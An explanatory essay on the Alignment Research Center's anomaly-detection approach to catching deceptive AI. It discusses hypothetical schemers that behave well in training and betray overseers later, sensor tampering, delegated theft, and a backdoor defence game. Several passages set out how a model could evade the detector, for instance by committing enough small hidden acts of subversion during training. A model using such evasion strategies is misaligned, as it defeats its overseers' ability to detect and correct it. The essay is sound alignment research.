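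Christiano compares Kumar's objection to a complaint about a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge before the first is complete. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out such a plan: define explanations, find them, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a particular explanation. In that post, ARC reports some intuition that the first and third steps are possible, and treats the second as the main technical risk. Kumar's objection is about the third step, and so far ARC can answer it only with that intuition.

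### Deceptive reasoning behind good behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that the same method will catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. ARC's post describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict videos but whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion that will lead to more paperclips.

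Varma objects that deceptive reasoning already produces such a model's good behaviour. The model might have read ARC's post on anomaly detection and behaved accordingly. Any full explanation of the trusted data would then include the deceptive reasoning, so it would also cover a betrayal.

Christiano is not sure he fully understands the example, but he thinks the method can handle it. Suppose the model decides in every case whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and on the trusted data it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth". The table compares the model's answers about the diamond with the answers this simpler explanation predicts.

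| Case | What the model expects | Its decision | Its answer | Answer predicted with the decision fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, no theft | Diamond stays | Tell the truth | Diamond stays | Diamond stays |
| Trusted, theft | Diamond goes | Tell the truth | Diamond goes | Diamond goes |
| Betrayal | Diamond goes | Betray | Diamond stays | Diamond goes |

Fixing the decision loses nothing on the trusted data, because the decision never varied there, so the simpler sub-explanation is plausibly good. In the betrayal, this sub-explanation predicts the opposite of the model's answer, so the score is 0 and the method flags the case. In terms of cumulants, the sub-explanation keeps the average of the decision and drops its variance, which was zero on the trusted data.

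The reply also applies if the model, instead of making a single yes-or-no decision, compares the benefit of each possible lie with the penalty it expects if someone catches it. The expected penalty may differ from case to case, but as long as its average exceeds the benefit of lying in every trusted case, a sub-explanation can use the average and still predict honest answers in all of them. When the model later expects no penalty and lies, the sub-explanation will still predict an honest answer.

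ARC also considers an honest predictor that suspects it is in a simulation. It reasons that its simulators may want to influence predictors like itself, probably by introducing errors at key moments, so at those moments it forecasts an error. In one sense its reason never changes, since it always forecasts what it expects to see. But if the suspicion never affected a forecast in training, a sub-explanation can omit the suspicion and will then not cover the forecast of an error. ARC therefore expects to treat this predictor the same way as a deceptive one.

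Christiano's reply to this first case is more convincing than his reply to Kumar because he specifies what to change in the explanation and what follows from that change. He assumes that the explanation is detailed enough to include the model's decision. He thinks a good explanation must include it, since an explanation without the fact that the model always chooses honesty would not match the model's behaviour at all. He also assumes that the model almost never decided otherwise on the trusted data.

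Varma's second case returns to permanence. An "alien philosophy" explains the model's behaviour on the trusted data, but its notion of permanence differs from the human one, and a superintelligent robber exploits the difference. This strengthens Kumar's case, since a robber who searches for gaps will find even rare ones. Christiano again asks what the alien notion is and how the model implements it. He would accept an answer that uses fictional physics, but expects it to be hard to produce a concrete case that even looks like a failure.

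Fictional physics does make it easier to find a shared mechanism. In a world where every object dissolves at night and re-forms in the morning from a pattern left in the ground, a robber could take the diamond at dusk and a diamond would still form in the vault at dawn. The normal explanation would fully cover that morning. But the vault would contain exactly what it would have contained without the robber, so it is hard to say that the owner has lost anything. If the robber also alters the pattern so that only a worthless imitation forms, the owner has clearly lost the diamond, but then a step in the mechanism differs from the trusted cases. Varma's second case needs both a clear loss and an unchanged mechanism to succeed, and he does not give an example that has both.

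### The schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, he wrote a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans, which ARC recommends to readers interested in the objections. One obstacle concerns schemers, AI systems that cooperate with people only until they can gain power. Matolcsi suggests that a schemer obeys its overseers and later betrays them for the same reason, which is that it always does whatever will most help it gain power in the long term.

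He argues that if ARC's method defines the usual reason narrowly, it may flag a lot of harmless behaviour in new situations, but a broad definition would cover the betrayal. He does not see why there should be a definition that avoids both problems, though he adds that it is hard to argue about specifics when so little is known about what the algorithm would look like.

Christiano's reply to Varma addresses the broad definition. "It seeks power" explains both the obedience and the betrayal, but the sub-explanation that fixes the decision to be honest does not cover the betrayal, so the method still flags it. But the narrow definition may cause false alarms.

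Matolcsi adds that the schemer may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training. This threat is more serious because the decision to be honest would no longer be constant. Suppose the trusted data contain a million cases in which the diamond looks intact, but in some of them the model has let someone shave a sliver off the diamond and hidden the damage. If ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation must account for at least 999,000 of the cases.

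With 500 hidden thefts, an explanation that fixes the decision to be honest accounts for 999,500 cases, so it is plausibly good and the method will still flag a later betrayal. With 5,000 hidden thefts, the same explanation accounts for only 995,000 cases and no longer qualifies. Any qualifying sub-explanation must cover at least 4,000 of the 5,000 thefts. If the model uses the same calculation to hide the theft of a sliver and the theft of the whole diamond, every plausibly good sub-explanation covers both, and the method misses the larger theft.

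The builder could try to separate small thefts from large ones. This works if the model hides them in different ways, because a sub-explanation can then keep one method of concealment and drop the other. But if the model only weighs the gain from each theft against the risk, small and large thefts differ only in the amounts involved. An explanation could then separate them only by ceasing to apply above a certain amount, which the rule forbids because it sorts cases instead of dropping a mechanism.

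Raising ε to 0.01 would plausibly make the explanation with the fixed decision good again, but the method would then flag any honest reason that accounts for less than 1% of the trusted behaviour. The owners also don't know how many hidden thefts there are, so they don't know how far to raise ε.

The case with 5,000 thefts violates the method's assumption that ε is larger than the share of the behaviour that has a bad cause, so strictly it does not show that the method is unsound. But Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect training data that are diverse enough to be useful and still free of misbehaviour by the AI system. Xu suggested starting with an untrained policy, whose data would be clean but would include little of what a capable system does.

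The problem is worse for a model that has read ARC's post, a case Varma raises. Such a model would have a reason to hide small thefts more often than ε allows, even if it gained nothing from them, so that no plausibly good explanation could treat its honesty as fixed. This would work only if nobody noticed the thefts and training did not remove the habit. Both are possible if the training signal comes from the sensors the model is tampering with.

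However, subversion uses up the tolerance only if it affects the behaviour under test. If the model's small acts of subversion only waste the vault's electricity, for example, an explanation of the diamond's appearance can still treat the model's honesty about the diamond as fixed.

ARC's plans have also changed since Matolcsi left. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher writes that much of what is now central to the agenda is missing from Matolcsi's account. One newer idea makes it less important to identify a usual reason. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return as executive director, Christiano explains that one could use an explanation to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate would jump when the model tried to take over, even though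 the explanation would never include a statement that it was trying to. Similarly, for a chess program that sometimes doesn't try to win, the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games.

Such an estimate does not require anyone to decide whether a schemer's reasons are usual, but it helps only if an investigation would reveal the harm, so it does not yet address a schemer that can fool every investigation. Christiano accepts this limitation and says that, to deal with it, ARC will eventually have to refer to the causes of its observations as well as the observations themselves. The original proposal attempts this, but *Returning to ARC* says that ARC has not spent much time on it recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

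### Explanations by purpose

Matolcsi's other objection starts from how people explain ordinary events. He expects to find food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop has many fairly competent employees whose job is to put it there, even though he does not know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He argues that there is no other concise way to explain such things in a world full of agents, so a formal explanation of the diamond's appearance will also need steps of this kind.

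The danger is that such steps could make up the whole explanation. For example, the explanation that the cameras will show a diamond because a very competent AI system wants them to covers honest protection and tampering equally well. Matolcsi never found out how much explanation by purpose ARC would permit. He expected ARC to answer that an explanation needs to include only as much knowledge as the AI system has, but he did not understand how to put that into practice.

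An explanation by purpose does no harm when the predictor works out in detail how a plan leads to a picture. This is because the explanation in terms of light from a stable diamond is still available, and that explanation does not cover the tampering.

Delegation is a harder case. Suppose a plan hires a security firm and pays it for as long as the camera shows the diamond. The predictor may forecast a good picture because the guards are competent and want their money, without ever working out what they will do. Suppose also that 5% of the trusted cases involve honest guards, and that the predictor forecasts those pictures in the same way. If ε is 0.001, no plausibly good sub-explanation can omit the step from competence and pay to a good picture. That step applies equally to a firm that guards the diamond and to one that sells it and plays old footage to the camera.

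In Kumar's case, it helped to ask why the predictor forecast that the pedestal would look the same, because the answer was different when there was a theft. The same question does not help here, because the predictor bases its forecast of a good picture only on the firm being competent and having a reason to provide one, whether or not there is tampering.

The builder can reply that such a predictor does not know about the tampering, so the case is not a counterexample to a method for finding out what the predictor knows. This is correct if the predictor has no idea what the firm will do. But suppose it has worked out that this firm will sell the diamond, perhaps because it also forecasts the firm's bank balance, yet it still forecasts the picture only from the firm's competence and pay. It then knows about the tampering but does not use that knowledge in the forecast under test. Every plausibly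 good sub-explanation covers the forecast, so the method misses the theft.

This version meets the conditions for a counterexample better than the others, but it depends on how the predictor handled the trusted cases. If the predictor also traced the light from the diamond to the camera in those cases, a sub-explanation could use that route instead and would not cover the theft. The breaker therefore has to suppose that the predictor relied on the guards' purposes alone in more than ε of the trusted cases. Nobody has shown that training would produce such a predictor, but the idea is not obviously incoherent, and the predictor would save computation by not calculating the same picture twice.

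The planner adds to the danger because it can get a good forecast without intending any tampering. It can hand the job to anyone likely to make the camera show a good result, by whatever means.

Matolcsi is equally worried about an AI system that builds another AI system to do the job. In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, probably Christiano, replied to him, agreeing that people would not know whether the new system was aligned and adding that the AI system that built it would not know either. ARC does not claim that an aligned system will succeed at aligning its successors or at other difficult tasks. It hopes to help both human researchers and AI systems that do alignment research by developing methods they can use. It aims to align systems built in the current paradigm and does not promise to align all later ones.

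The reply concedes much of Matolcsi's point by limiting what ARC claims. The limit is reasonable if the first system does not know how its successor will behave. But a system might know that its successor will tamper with the cameras, and still forecast a good picture because the successor is competent and wants one. The limit does not cover that case, because the method is supposed to examine the system that has this knowledge.

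The same reply describes a stricter standard for explanations. ARC now hopes to explain everything inside a purely computational system and take as given only facts about the data that come from outside. By that standard, an explanation could not simply assert that the vault's AI system is competent. But the guards are part of the outside world, and ARC wants to represent roughly the same facts about that world as the AI system has learned. If the AI system has learned only that well-paid guards produce good pictures, the explanation will contain little more than that.

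The owners could protect themselves by keeping delegation out of the trusted data, or at least below ε. A sub-explanation could then drop the step that explains a good picture by the firm's competence and pay, and the method would flag dishonest firms, but also honest ones. If Matolcsi is right that much of the world can only be explained by what agents want, the vault would have to reject many good plans along with the bad ones.

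## The objection that two mechanisms may differ with no efficient way to tell them apart

The cases above depend on tampering that shares a mechanism with honest protection. A breaker can also accept that the two mechanisms differ but argue that nobody can tell which one produced a particular forecast. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s rule requires this information because it scores a new case by how much of that case each sub-explanation explains. The example with three reasons for a safe-looking diamond assumed that one could see which reason applied. In ARC's Game of Life example, the scientists can look at the grid to see whether a glider crossed it, but other computations may have nothing comparable to look at.

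A discriminator is an algorithm that identifies which of two mechanisms produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Christiano, 2022) states the conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms have an efficient discriminator. In computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

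In the discussion of the post, Christiano describes what a counterexample would look like. Take a function *f* that outputs 0 or 1, and run it on random inputs. Suppose a heuristic argument shows that *f* outputs 1 at least 10% of the time, and that it does so in two steps:

1. Some property φ holds for 10% of inputs.
2. Whenever φ holds, *f* outputs 1.

Suppose also that no similarly simple argument reaches the same conclusion without mentioning φ, and that *f* occasionally outputs 1 for inputs that lack φ. If no efficient test can tell whether a given input has φ, the conjecture is false. In the vault example, *f* would be "the diamond looks safe" and φ would be "the diamond is there".

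In 2022, Christiano knew of no function with two mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. The simplest circuit with two mechanisms outputs 1 if either *A* or *B* is true, and checking *A* and *B* distinguishes them. In another of his examples, the input fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square in the middle of a much larger Game of Life grid, and the circuit outputs 1 if any cell on the grid's right-hand edge comes alive within a million steps. Usually a glider causes this, and occasionally a rarer moving pattern does, but anyone watching the grid can tell which.

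Even so, he thought there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He considered this high enough to make the conjecture a priority until somebody refuted it. One argument for the conjecture is that it would be odd for a structure hidden in a circuit to affect the output and yet be impossible to detect. He gave this argument little weight because some mathematical circuits respond to a hidden structure without making it explicit. For example, a primality test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

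ARC gives two main reasons to doubt the claim. First, it covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. The failure to find a counterexample to such a broad claim is weak evidence for it, especially when nobody can state the claim precisely. Without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", few mathematicians will engage with it, and its defenders can always adjust what counts as distinct to exclude an apparent counterexample. Second, a training process might find a mechanism but not the discriminator, even if a discriminator exists. Christiano gives an example from primality testing.

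### Primes and Carmichael numbers

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Compute the remainder when *a*ⁿ is divided by *n*.
3. Pass *n* if the remainder is *a*.

The second step is fast because you can compute a large power by repeated squaring, which takes about a thousand squarings for a 300-digit number. Every prime passes for every *a*, while most composite numbers fail for some *a*, so trying a few values catches nearly all of them.

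Carmichael numbers are the exceptions. They are composite, but they pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A rule known as Korselt's criterion identifies them. A composite number *n* is a Carmichael number exactly when it meets two conditions:

- *n* is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it more than once.
- For every prime *p* that divides *n*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1.

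For 561, the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. The square-free condition is necessary. The number 9 meets the other condition, because its only prime factor is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 8. But 9 fails the test, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 9.

The criterion also shows why 561 passes. If *a* is not a multiple of 17, then *a*¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 16, *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, so *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of 17, both remainders are zero. The same argument works for 3 and 11, so *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* also leave the same remainder when divided by the product of the three primes, 561. A prime *n* passes for a simpler reason, because its only prime factor is *n*, and *n* − 1 divides itself. A composite number's factors usually make it fail the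 test, but the effects of a Carmichael number's factors cancel out, and ARC describes such a number as the result of "a bunch of favorable coincidences".

Some tests can separate Carmichael numbers from primes. The Miller-Rabin test, for example, checks the intermediate steps in computing *a*ⁿ⁻¹. In arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, the only numbers whose square is 1 are 1 and −1, so if any other square root of 1 turns up, *n* is composite.

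To apply the test to 561, divide 560 by 2 until the result is odd, which gives 35. Then raise 2 to the power 35 and keep squaring:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor −1 (which is the same as 560 here), so 561 is composite. The result also yields factors. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, 66 and 68 must each share a factor with 561, and these factors are 33 and 17. Most other values of *a* would have worked as well as 2, because only 10 of the 560 possible values fail to show that 561 is composite.

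The Fermat test would have been a convincing counterexample to the conjecture if mathematicians had shown that no efficient test could separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The test fits Christiano's description well. Roughly one in log *n* numbers near *n* passes, and he knows of no way to show this without first showing that roughly one in log *n* is prime, so primality seems to be the real reason for most passes.

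### From numbers to sensors

ARC draws the analogy with sensors that show smiling human faces. It works the same way for the vault:

| Numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass the Fermat test. | The predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond. |
| "*n* is prime" explains most passes. | "The diamond is in the vault" explains most of these forecasts. |
| Carmichael numbers also pass. | Some actions that tamper with the cameras get the same forecast. |
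| Someone searches for a number that passes and has a further property *P*. | The planner searches for a feasible action that gets this forecast. |
| *P* is rare among primes and common among composites. | Protecting the diamond is hard and faking it is easy. |

The last two rows show why rare exceptions matter. No prime is both larger than 11 and a multiple of 11, but a search for one that treats "passes the Fermat test for every *a*" as the definition of a prime will return 561. Similarly, a planner with a task it cannot do honestly may return an action that makes the cameras show success without completing the task.

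ARC's rule handles 561 correctly, provided someone can carry it out. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers, so primes account for more than 99.9% of the numbers that pass for every *a*. If ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation can attribute every pass to primality and ignore the Carmichael numbers. This sub-explanation does not cover 561, so its score is 0 and it is flagged. But to calculate the score, someone has to determine whether 561 is prime. That is easy for 561 but impractical for a 300-digit number without a good primality test. Owners who cannot calculate the score must either clear every number that passes, including Carmichael numbers, or flag them all.

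Earlier, Christiano told Steiner that a computer can quickly check a proposed sub-explanation even if finding it is hard. This still holds for 561 in a limited sense, because anyone can confirm that it is composite by multiplying 3, 11 and 17. But someone has to find the factors first, and for large numbers this can take far longer than any run of the Fermat test.

One commenter regards the Fermat example as a failure of capability rather than alignment. If the training data contain no Carmichael numbers, he argues, the AI system cannot learn about them. He compares this to tampering by "etheric interference", an imaginary effect that nobody knows about and never shows up in the data. An AI system could not deliberately use a method it did not know existed, and if someone else used it, the remedy would be to add those cases to the training data.

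Christiano replies that the two situations differ in what the system can predict. A system that runs the Fermat test will correctly predict that 561 passes, even if it has never seen a Carmichael number and has no concept of one. It can therefore select 561 by trying candidates at random until one passes. It would not select an action that depends on etheric interference, because it could not predict that the action would work. Christiano worries only about tampering that the system can predict with the same reasoning it learned in training.

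Another commenter asks how people could tell good behaviour from bad if the AI system cannot do so even in principle, and suspects that in such a case the owners have asked for something incoherent. The example of prime numbers suggests that a request can be coherent even when there is no efficient way to check it. The definition of a prime was clear before anyone had a fast and reliable test, and anyone with enough time could apply it by trying every possible divisor. The owners of the vault also know what they mean by a missing diamond and could check by opening the door, so they lack only a way to check a plan before they carry it out.

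It is less clear that the case counts as a failure to elicit knowledge. A predictor that resembled the Fermat test would not know whether the diamond was in the vault, and a counterexample to a method for ELK requires a model that does. ARC accepts that one could exclude the case on these grounds but is reluctant to do so. Christiano fears that people could use a word as vague as "knowledge" to dismiss every failure they do not understand. The planner would still choose harmful actions, whether or not the predictor knew they were harmful. So even if the case did not count as a failure to elicit knowledge, it would show that the method could not keep the diamond safe.

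Nobody has described a predictor of the physical world that works like the Fermat test. The commenter who raised etheric interference thinks it would have to be much stranger than a physics simulation, because a simulation that traces causes and effects would differ internally depending on whether tampering occurred. Christiano agrees that such a model would be bizarre and thinks it should be possible to rule it out somehow. ARC suggests it would be strange because "is prime" has little internal structure and is more like a bare fact. A diamond has a position, a shape and a history, which a predictor needs for many other forecasts, such as what happens if someone turns off the lights or moves the pedestal.

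### Determinants that vanish by cancellation

Christiano's other mathematical example concerns square matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The determinant of such a matrix is a single number, found by adding and subtracting products that each contain exactly one entry from each row and each column. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

If most entries of a large matrix are zero, most of these products are zero too. A product with no zero factors corresponds to a perfect matching, which pairs every row with a different column through a non-zero entry. The determinant can therefore be zero either because there is no perfect matching, so every product is zero, or because there are several perfect matchings whose products happen to cancel.

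In Christiano's version, the circuit pseudorandomly generates a sparse matrix and outputs 1 if its determinant is zero. He makes the matrix sparse enough that it has no perfect matching 1% of the time. The entries come from a large finite field, a number system with finitely many elements that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it is extremely rare for the determinant's nonzero terms to cancel to zero. The lack of a perfect matching corresponds to the normal reason for the diamond's appearance, and cancellation corresponds to tampering.

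To tell the two apart, keep the zeros where they are, replace the other entries with fresh random ones, and compute the determinant again. Two small matrices show how this works:

| Rows of the matrix | Determinant | Reason | New random entries | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | No perfect matching | (3, 0) and (5, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 4 − 4 = 0 | Cancellation | (3, 1) and (2, 5) | 15 − 2 = 13 |

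New entries almost always break the cancellation if a perfect matching exists, and the determinant stays zero if none does. This follows from the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, which Cook (2026), in *Spot checking polynomial identities*, states for polynomials over a finite field. If one picks the values of the variables at random from a field with |*F*| elements, a nonzero polynomial of total degree *d* evaluates to zero with probability at most *d*/|*F*|. The determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix is a polynomial of degree *n* in its entries. With a thousand rows and a field of about a billion elements, the new determinant is therefore zero despite an existing matching at most about once in a million tries.

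This supports the conjecture, because the original circuit never lists any matchings and the discriminator doesn't need to find one either. Christiano also mentions a harder version, which he credits to Dan Kane, based on exact matchings. In the exact-matching problem, some of the non-zero entries are red, and the task is to decide whether there is a perfect matching with exactly *k* red entries. The standard approach multiplies each red entry by a variable *y*, so that the *y*ᵏ term of the determinant collects the products with exactly *k* red entries. This term can also be zero either because there are no such products or because they cancel.

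Fresh random entries separate these two cases too, for the same reason as before. This version is harder because ordinary perfect matchings are easy to find without determinants, so a discriminator for the simpler problem could ignore the algebra, whereas the usual fast method for exact matchings itself computes a randomised determinant. The discriminator and the circuit it examines then use the same mathematics, which is closer to what ARC would need for a model whose workings nobody has described in any other way.

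### A polynomial that is zero everywhere

A commenter on the post proposed a case in which discrimination is hard. It depends on the difference between a polynomial that is identically zero, meaning that all its coefficients are zero, and one that evaluates to zero everywhere, meaning that every possible input gives zero. The two are equivalent over the ordinary numbers, but not over a small finite field. In the field that contains only 0 and 1, the polynomial *x*² − *x* is zero for both possible values of *x*, although its coefficients are not all zero. By the lemma in Cook, this can happen only if the degree is at least as large as the field, and here both are 2.

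It is easy to check whether a polynomial is identically zero. Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan (2024) describe the usual method, which is to evaluate the polynomial at a random point and see whether the result is zero. If the field is too small for this to work, one can pick the point from a larger field that contains it. For example, *x*² − *x* is zero everywhere in the field with two elements, but in the field with four elements it equals 1 at two of them.

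But it is hard to check whether a polynomial evaluates to zero everywhere on the original field. Any logical formula becomes a polynomial over 0 and 1 when *xy* replaces "*x* and *y*" and 1 − *x* replaces "not *x*". The polynomial is 1 for inputs that make the formula true and 0 for all others, so it is zero everywhere exactly when no input makes the formula true. Deciding this is co-NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect there to be an efficient algorithm for it in general.

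The commenter lets *f* output 1 when a polynomial is not identically zero, meaning that it has at least one non-zero coefficient. Such a polynomial usually takes a non-zero value somewhere on the original field, but occasionally it is zero everywhere on that field. If these two cases count as different mechanisms, there is probably no efficient discriminator between them. The commenter calls the example "not 100% satisfying" because it needs logical inversions to fit what Christiano asked for.

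A more serious weakness is that the two mechanisms do not seem distinct by Christiano's own standard, which requires that no similarly simple argument can omit the property φ. Here φ is "the polynomial has a non-zero value somewhere on the original field", but a simple argument works without it. The polynomial has a non-zero coefficient, so a random point from a large enough field will probably give a non-zero value, and *f* outputs 1. This argument applies equally well to the usual cases and the exceptions. Christiano allows for this. When an argument treats two cases separately, he hopes to find either an efficient discriminator or a better argument that unifies the cases and shows that they were never separate mechanisms.

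A breaker could respond that the owners may still care about φ. If the vault is safe only when the polynomial has a non-zero value on the original field, the normal explanation of *f* would also cover the dangerous cases, and the rule would not flag them. But this is Kumar's objection again, in which the model's concept only resembles the one people care about. And because the difference is so hard to compute, an efficient predictor would generally not have computed it, so there would be no knowledge to elicit.

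One could try to unify primes and Carmichael numbers in the same way. A number *n* passes the Fermat test for every *a* exactly when it is square-free and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*, and primes also meet these conditions. This gives a single explanation of why any particular number passes, but not of why so many do, because the only known way to show that many numbers meet the conditions is to count the primes. So the Fermat test remains the better example of two mechanisms, although an efficient discriminator exists for it. Christiano has not ruled out that primes and Carmichael numbers are, in some precise sense, less distinct than honest protection and tampering. If they are, he may have misjudged how relevant the example is.

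### Whether anyone could find the discriminator

The Miller-Rabin test shows that a discriminator exists for the Fermat test, but ARC also needs a way to find one for a model that nobody understands. Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates the two claims:

- Existence: for a given model, some efficient algorithm takes an input and reports which mechanism the model uses on it.
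- Findability: some efficient algorithm takes the model itself and produces such a discriminator.

The existence of an efficient test for telling two mechanisms apart does not guarantee that we can find it. Efficient tests for primes are known to exist, but Benton notes that no known general method would have produced the Miller-Rabin test, or any other good test, from the Fermat test alone.

Whether an efficient discriminator exists affects which other methods could work. ARC argues that if none exists, training cannot produce a reporter that answers questions honestly, because gradient descent cannot learn an algorithm that does not exist, however well the training rewards honesty. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, would not help either. But if a discriminator exists and the only problem is that training fails to find it, studying the model might reveal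 it.

Benton suspects, as Christiano does, that a discriminator does not always exist. He is more hopeful about tampering, because if no algorithm could tell it from good outcomes, aligning a system that might tamper would be hopeless. This is a sensible reason to work on the assumption that a discriminator exists, but it is not evidence that one does, and Benton says he is at least inclined to focus on worlds where one does. He hopes that something specific to tampering makes it easier to detect than an arbitrary mechanism.

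Christiano does not think findability can be true as Benton states it, because someone could scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm could recover its structure. He considers this harmless, since whoever produced the scrambled circuit could just as easily have learned how to unscramble it. He therefore proposes a weaker form of findability, in which a general program takes the model, the explanation of its behaviour and a string of advice, and returns a discriminator. The advice must be no harder to learn than the model. He still cares about existence, mainly because its difficulty is the best reason to think the weaker form of findability is impossible too.

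For the Fermat test, the model would be the test, the explanation would be that most numbers that pass do so because they are prime, and the output should be a test that rejects Carmichael numbers. ARC wants the advice to contain fewer parameters than the Fermat test. Gradient descent has already found the Fermat test in this scenario, so it should also be able to find shorter advice. ARC admits that this would not be decisive, because length is not the only thing that can make one learning problem harder than another.

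For example, ARC imagines advice that marks certain parts of the original circuit to be randomized. This is enough for determinants, because the discriminator only has to redraw the non-zero entries. It does not work directly for the Fermat test, whose only random part is *a*. Redrawing *a* never exposes 561, because the coincidence lies in the factors of *n*.

ARC finds a randomised version of another primality test, AKS, more promising. It replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is a variable, and checks whether

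(*a* + *X*)ⁿ = *a* + *X*ⁿ,

with every coefficient replaced by its remainder after division by *n*. If *X* is zero, this is the Fermat test. If *n* is prime, all the terms in between disappear, because their coefficients are multiples of *n*. If *n* is 561 and *a* is 1, the coefficient of *X*³ leaves a remainder of 187, so 561 fails. For large *n* there would be far too many terms to write out, so the test treats *X*ʳ as 1 for some small number *r*, which leaves only *r* terms. A composite number still fails with high probability.

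The AKS test thus has the same form as the Fermat test, with a richer object in place of *a*. Christiano thinks a short piece of advice could plausibly describe this change, though he sees no obvious way to write it. If someone found a way, he would be meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture, because he focuses on primality as the case that looks most hopeless.

The Miller-Rabin test gives a different reason for some hope. One common way of computing 2⁵⁶¹ passes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the Fermat test may already produce 67 as an intermediate result. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. A learner that studied the intermediate results on trusted data might notice this regularity and flag 561 because 67 breaks it. But this depends on how the model orders its multiplications. Another common method starts from 2, 2², 2⁴ and 2⁸, and never computes those four powers.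 It passes exactly the same numbers, but its intermediate results contain nothing of this sort for the learner to notice.

People knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a test that worked on Carmichael numbers. ARC points out that an automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have to discover something fundamental about primality that nobody knew until the 1970s, and do it without using any facts about numbers. Christiano calls this "a tall order". In the vault, nearly all the trusted cases are honest, so the learner would have examples of the mechanism the owners want. Primality testing offers the same kind of examples, since nearly every number that passes the Fermat test is prime, but Christiano still does not know how to turn them into a better test.

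## What backdoor theorems and experiments show about telling mechanisms apart

Nobody designed the Fermat test to have two mechanisms, but researchers can also add a second mechanism to a model on purpose and test whether a detector flags it. They usually do this with a backdoor, a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs that contain a hidden trigger and normally on all others.

The Alignment Research Center post on anomaly detection recommends backdoors as a test for detectors. An experimenter trains a model on ordinary data and also trains it to give a large output on special inputs. The model then has two known reasons for a large output, and the experimenter knows which one applies, so they can easily check whether a detector is right. The experiment also works in very small models.

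The defender can see the suspect input, just as the owners of the vault can see the plan they are asking about. ARC expects judging a given input to be "radically easier" than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing any such input. When a reader of the post asked why the defender could not memorise known attack inputs, Xu replied that the defender has to specify the defence before the attacker picks the input.

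### The backdoor game

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a game. The game uses functions that take a string of *n* bits and output 0 or 1, all from a fixed class, such as decision trees of a certain size. It also uses a small limit ε, which is different from the tolerance, although the paper uses the same letter.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
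2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but it may disagree on no more than a share ε of inputs from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees a complete description of the function it receives, the suspect input and the output. It can draw more random inputs from *D* and run the function on them, but it never sees the other function. The defender wins if it accepts *f*, if it rejects *f*\*, or if the attacker exceeds the limit. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including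 attackers who know the strategy.

Christiano and colleagues designed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. *D* stands for the training distribution, *f* for a cooperative model, *f*\* for a model that only pretends to cooperate, and *x*\* for an input on which it stops pretending.

The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing *f* from the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. They could choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an *f*\* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whatever the coin toss, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with a different input. No strategy could beat guessing, even though the class is extremely simple. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game with a fixed distribution,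 points out that an attacker who chooses *D* is harder to defend against but has no influence over the trigger.

### When the defender can win

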